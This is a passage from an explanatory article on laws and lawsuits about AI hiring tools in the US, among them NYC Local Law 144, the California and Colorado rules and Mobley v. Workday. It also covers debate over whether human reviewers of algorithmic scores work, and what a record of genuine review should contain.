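Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law does not require a person to review the tool's recommendations. Under the city's rules, the law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can therefore argue that its recruiters give the score too little weight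 for the law to apply.

Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an investigation in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. That doesn't show how many broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The law places all the obligations on the employer, and the vendor may refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. An analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and opaque methods. Some audits measured the mix of people who advanced instead of how the tool had filtered qualified candidates.

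Regulations under California's civil rights law, in force since October 2025, confirm that an employer can be liable for discrimination caused by an automated system, even if the system only helps a person decide. A vendor that acts as the employer's agent can be liable as well. Employers must keep the system's data for four years, and evidence that they tested for bias, or failed to, can count in a lawsuit.

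Of these laws, California's privacy regulations define a human reviewer most precisely. From January 2027, larger businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about hiring must give notice and explain how the technology works. Human involvement exempts a decision from these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who only glances at a red score would not meet the second condition, and a manager who studies the CV but can't restore a rejected applicant would not meet the third.

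Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. An employer would have to assess a tool's impact, tell rejected applicants the main reasons, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Sharma and Molamohammadi also report a duty to notify the Attorney General within 90 days of discovering discriminatory outcomes. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026, and lawmakers continued to debate a narrower replacement, so employers should confirm which text and date now apply.

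### Mobley v. Workday

American discrimination law has traditionally held the employer responsible, on the assumption that it controls hiring from start to finish. A lawsuit in California is testing whether the software vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the vendor Workday rather than the employers after he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied.

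Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated to it the rejecting and advancing of applicants, which is traditionally part of their job. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same work.

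In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. In July she ruled that it also covered applicants whom Workday had processed with HiredScore, an AI product it had bought. The rulings established that a vendor can't get such a claim dismissed just by arguing that a human makes the final decision, but they didn't decide whether the tools discriminated. If Mobley wins on the agency theory, the employers could still be liable, because under American law an employer and its agent can both be responsible for the same discrimination.

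### Does requiring a reviewer make things worse?

Nearly all these laws assume that a competent reviewer improves the decision. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies also do harm. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a tool that nobody would accept on its own. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

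The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The hiring evidence fits Green's first point fairly well. None of Cecil's five experiments reached the break-even ratio, and Wilson's participants reproduced most of the AI's bias. His second point is harder to test, but Talenteria gave the kind of reassurance he means when it answered criticism of its varying scores by noting that human reviewers also differ. The recruiter who felt in control because she was "the responsible one" is already in the position Elish describes.

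Defenders of human decision-makers reply that reviewers do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as justifying a decision, treating the person with dignity and taking responsibility. A rejected applicant can explain the PostgreSQL line to a recruiter, who can act on the explanation. Recruiters may also have information that the tool lacks, and at Jobindex they reduced the tool's gender imbalance.

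But these arguments support having a person at particular points in the process, such as an appeal, which needs someone who can listen and change the result. They don't justify having a recruiter approve 600 scores a day, which serves neither accuracy nor dignity. Crootof and colleagues themselves want lawmakers to specify what the human's job is.

Green would require a government agency to show, before using a tool, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that there is evidence its form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification. He doesn't propose removing people and leaving the algorithm in charge. An employer could gather evidence about its own oversight by measuring its recruiters' catch rate and false override rate on files with known answers before it starts using the tool.

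Private employers have no public to ask for approval, and the AI Act provides no close substitute. Employers must inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system on staff in the workplace, but they don't need the representatives' agreement, and job applicants have no representatives. The weakest part of Green's proposal when applied to hiring is therefore that it's unclear who could refuse approval. This problem doesn't affect the proposal's demand for evidence, because a regulator or a court could ask for the same measurements after a complaint.

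### What a record of review must contain

IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, observes that companies asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. A chart shows who was supposed to review the applicant, but employers need a record that the review took place.

TechTarget's *AI hiring needs a decision trail* lists what an employer should be able to reconstruct after an AI interview: the questions, the candidate's answers, what the AI highlighted, what the recruiter reviewed and where the final human judgement came in. It should also be clear whether the score served as one input, a ranking or a cutoff. Most of the technical data will already be in the log. The part that shows review is what the recruiter added, as in these two possible entries for the backend engineer:

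| | Shows only approval | Shows review |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice | Reject | Reject, 4 out of 10, "no evidence of SQL"; used for ranking, with no cutoff |
| Recruiter's own judgement | None | 8 out of 10, entered before the score appeared |
| Evidence | "CV reviewed" | Page 2: designed PostgreSQL tables |
| Decision and reason | "Agree with assessment" | Interview; table design meets the SQL requirement |
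| Reviewer | HR team | A named recruiter, trained on this tool, who can advance applicants without approval |
| Time | Batch of 60 approved at 16:58 | Opened 10:02, decided 10:08 |

Recruiters should record evidence when they agree with the AI as well as when they override it. If only overrides need evidence, the employer will have nothing to show that recruiters examined the other files. For a rejection, the recruiter can name the missing requirement and the sections of the file they searched. If a cutoff rejected someone automatically, the record should state that no one reviewed the file, since a recruiter's name would falsely imply that someone had.

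Even a full entry can mislead, because people can open every relevant page and still miss the error, as Reichenbach's experiment showed. A specific reason is harder to fake, but a recruiter can now have a language model write one in seconds. An auditor can compare the reasons in a sample of entries with the CVs and look for the same sentence used for dozens of candidates. The auditor could also ask the recruiter to explain a few recent decisions without the notes.

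The record also needs to include decisions made before anyone applied, such as who chose the criteria, whether AI drafted them, who set the cutoff and how many files each recruiter had to finish in a day. Without that daily quota, nobody can tell whether six minutes on one file was normal or an exception made for the audit.

An employer may later have to explain a hiring decision or produce records of it. Punzi and colleagues note that Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a high-risk system a right to a meaningful explanation from the employer. Under the 2026 amendments, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the authority that supervises the AI market, which can request it from the vendor or the employer. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for these purposes, because a discrimination claim may arrive later. An employer that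 also hires in California must keep its automated-decision data for four years. It could keep the recruiter's reasons for the same period if data protection law allows it to hold the applicant's details that long.
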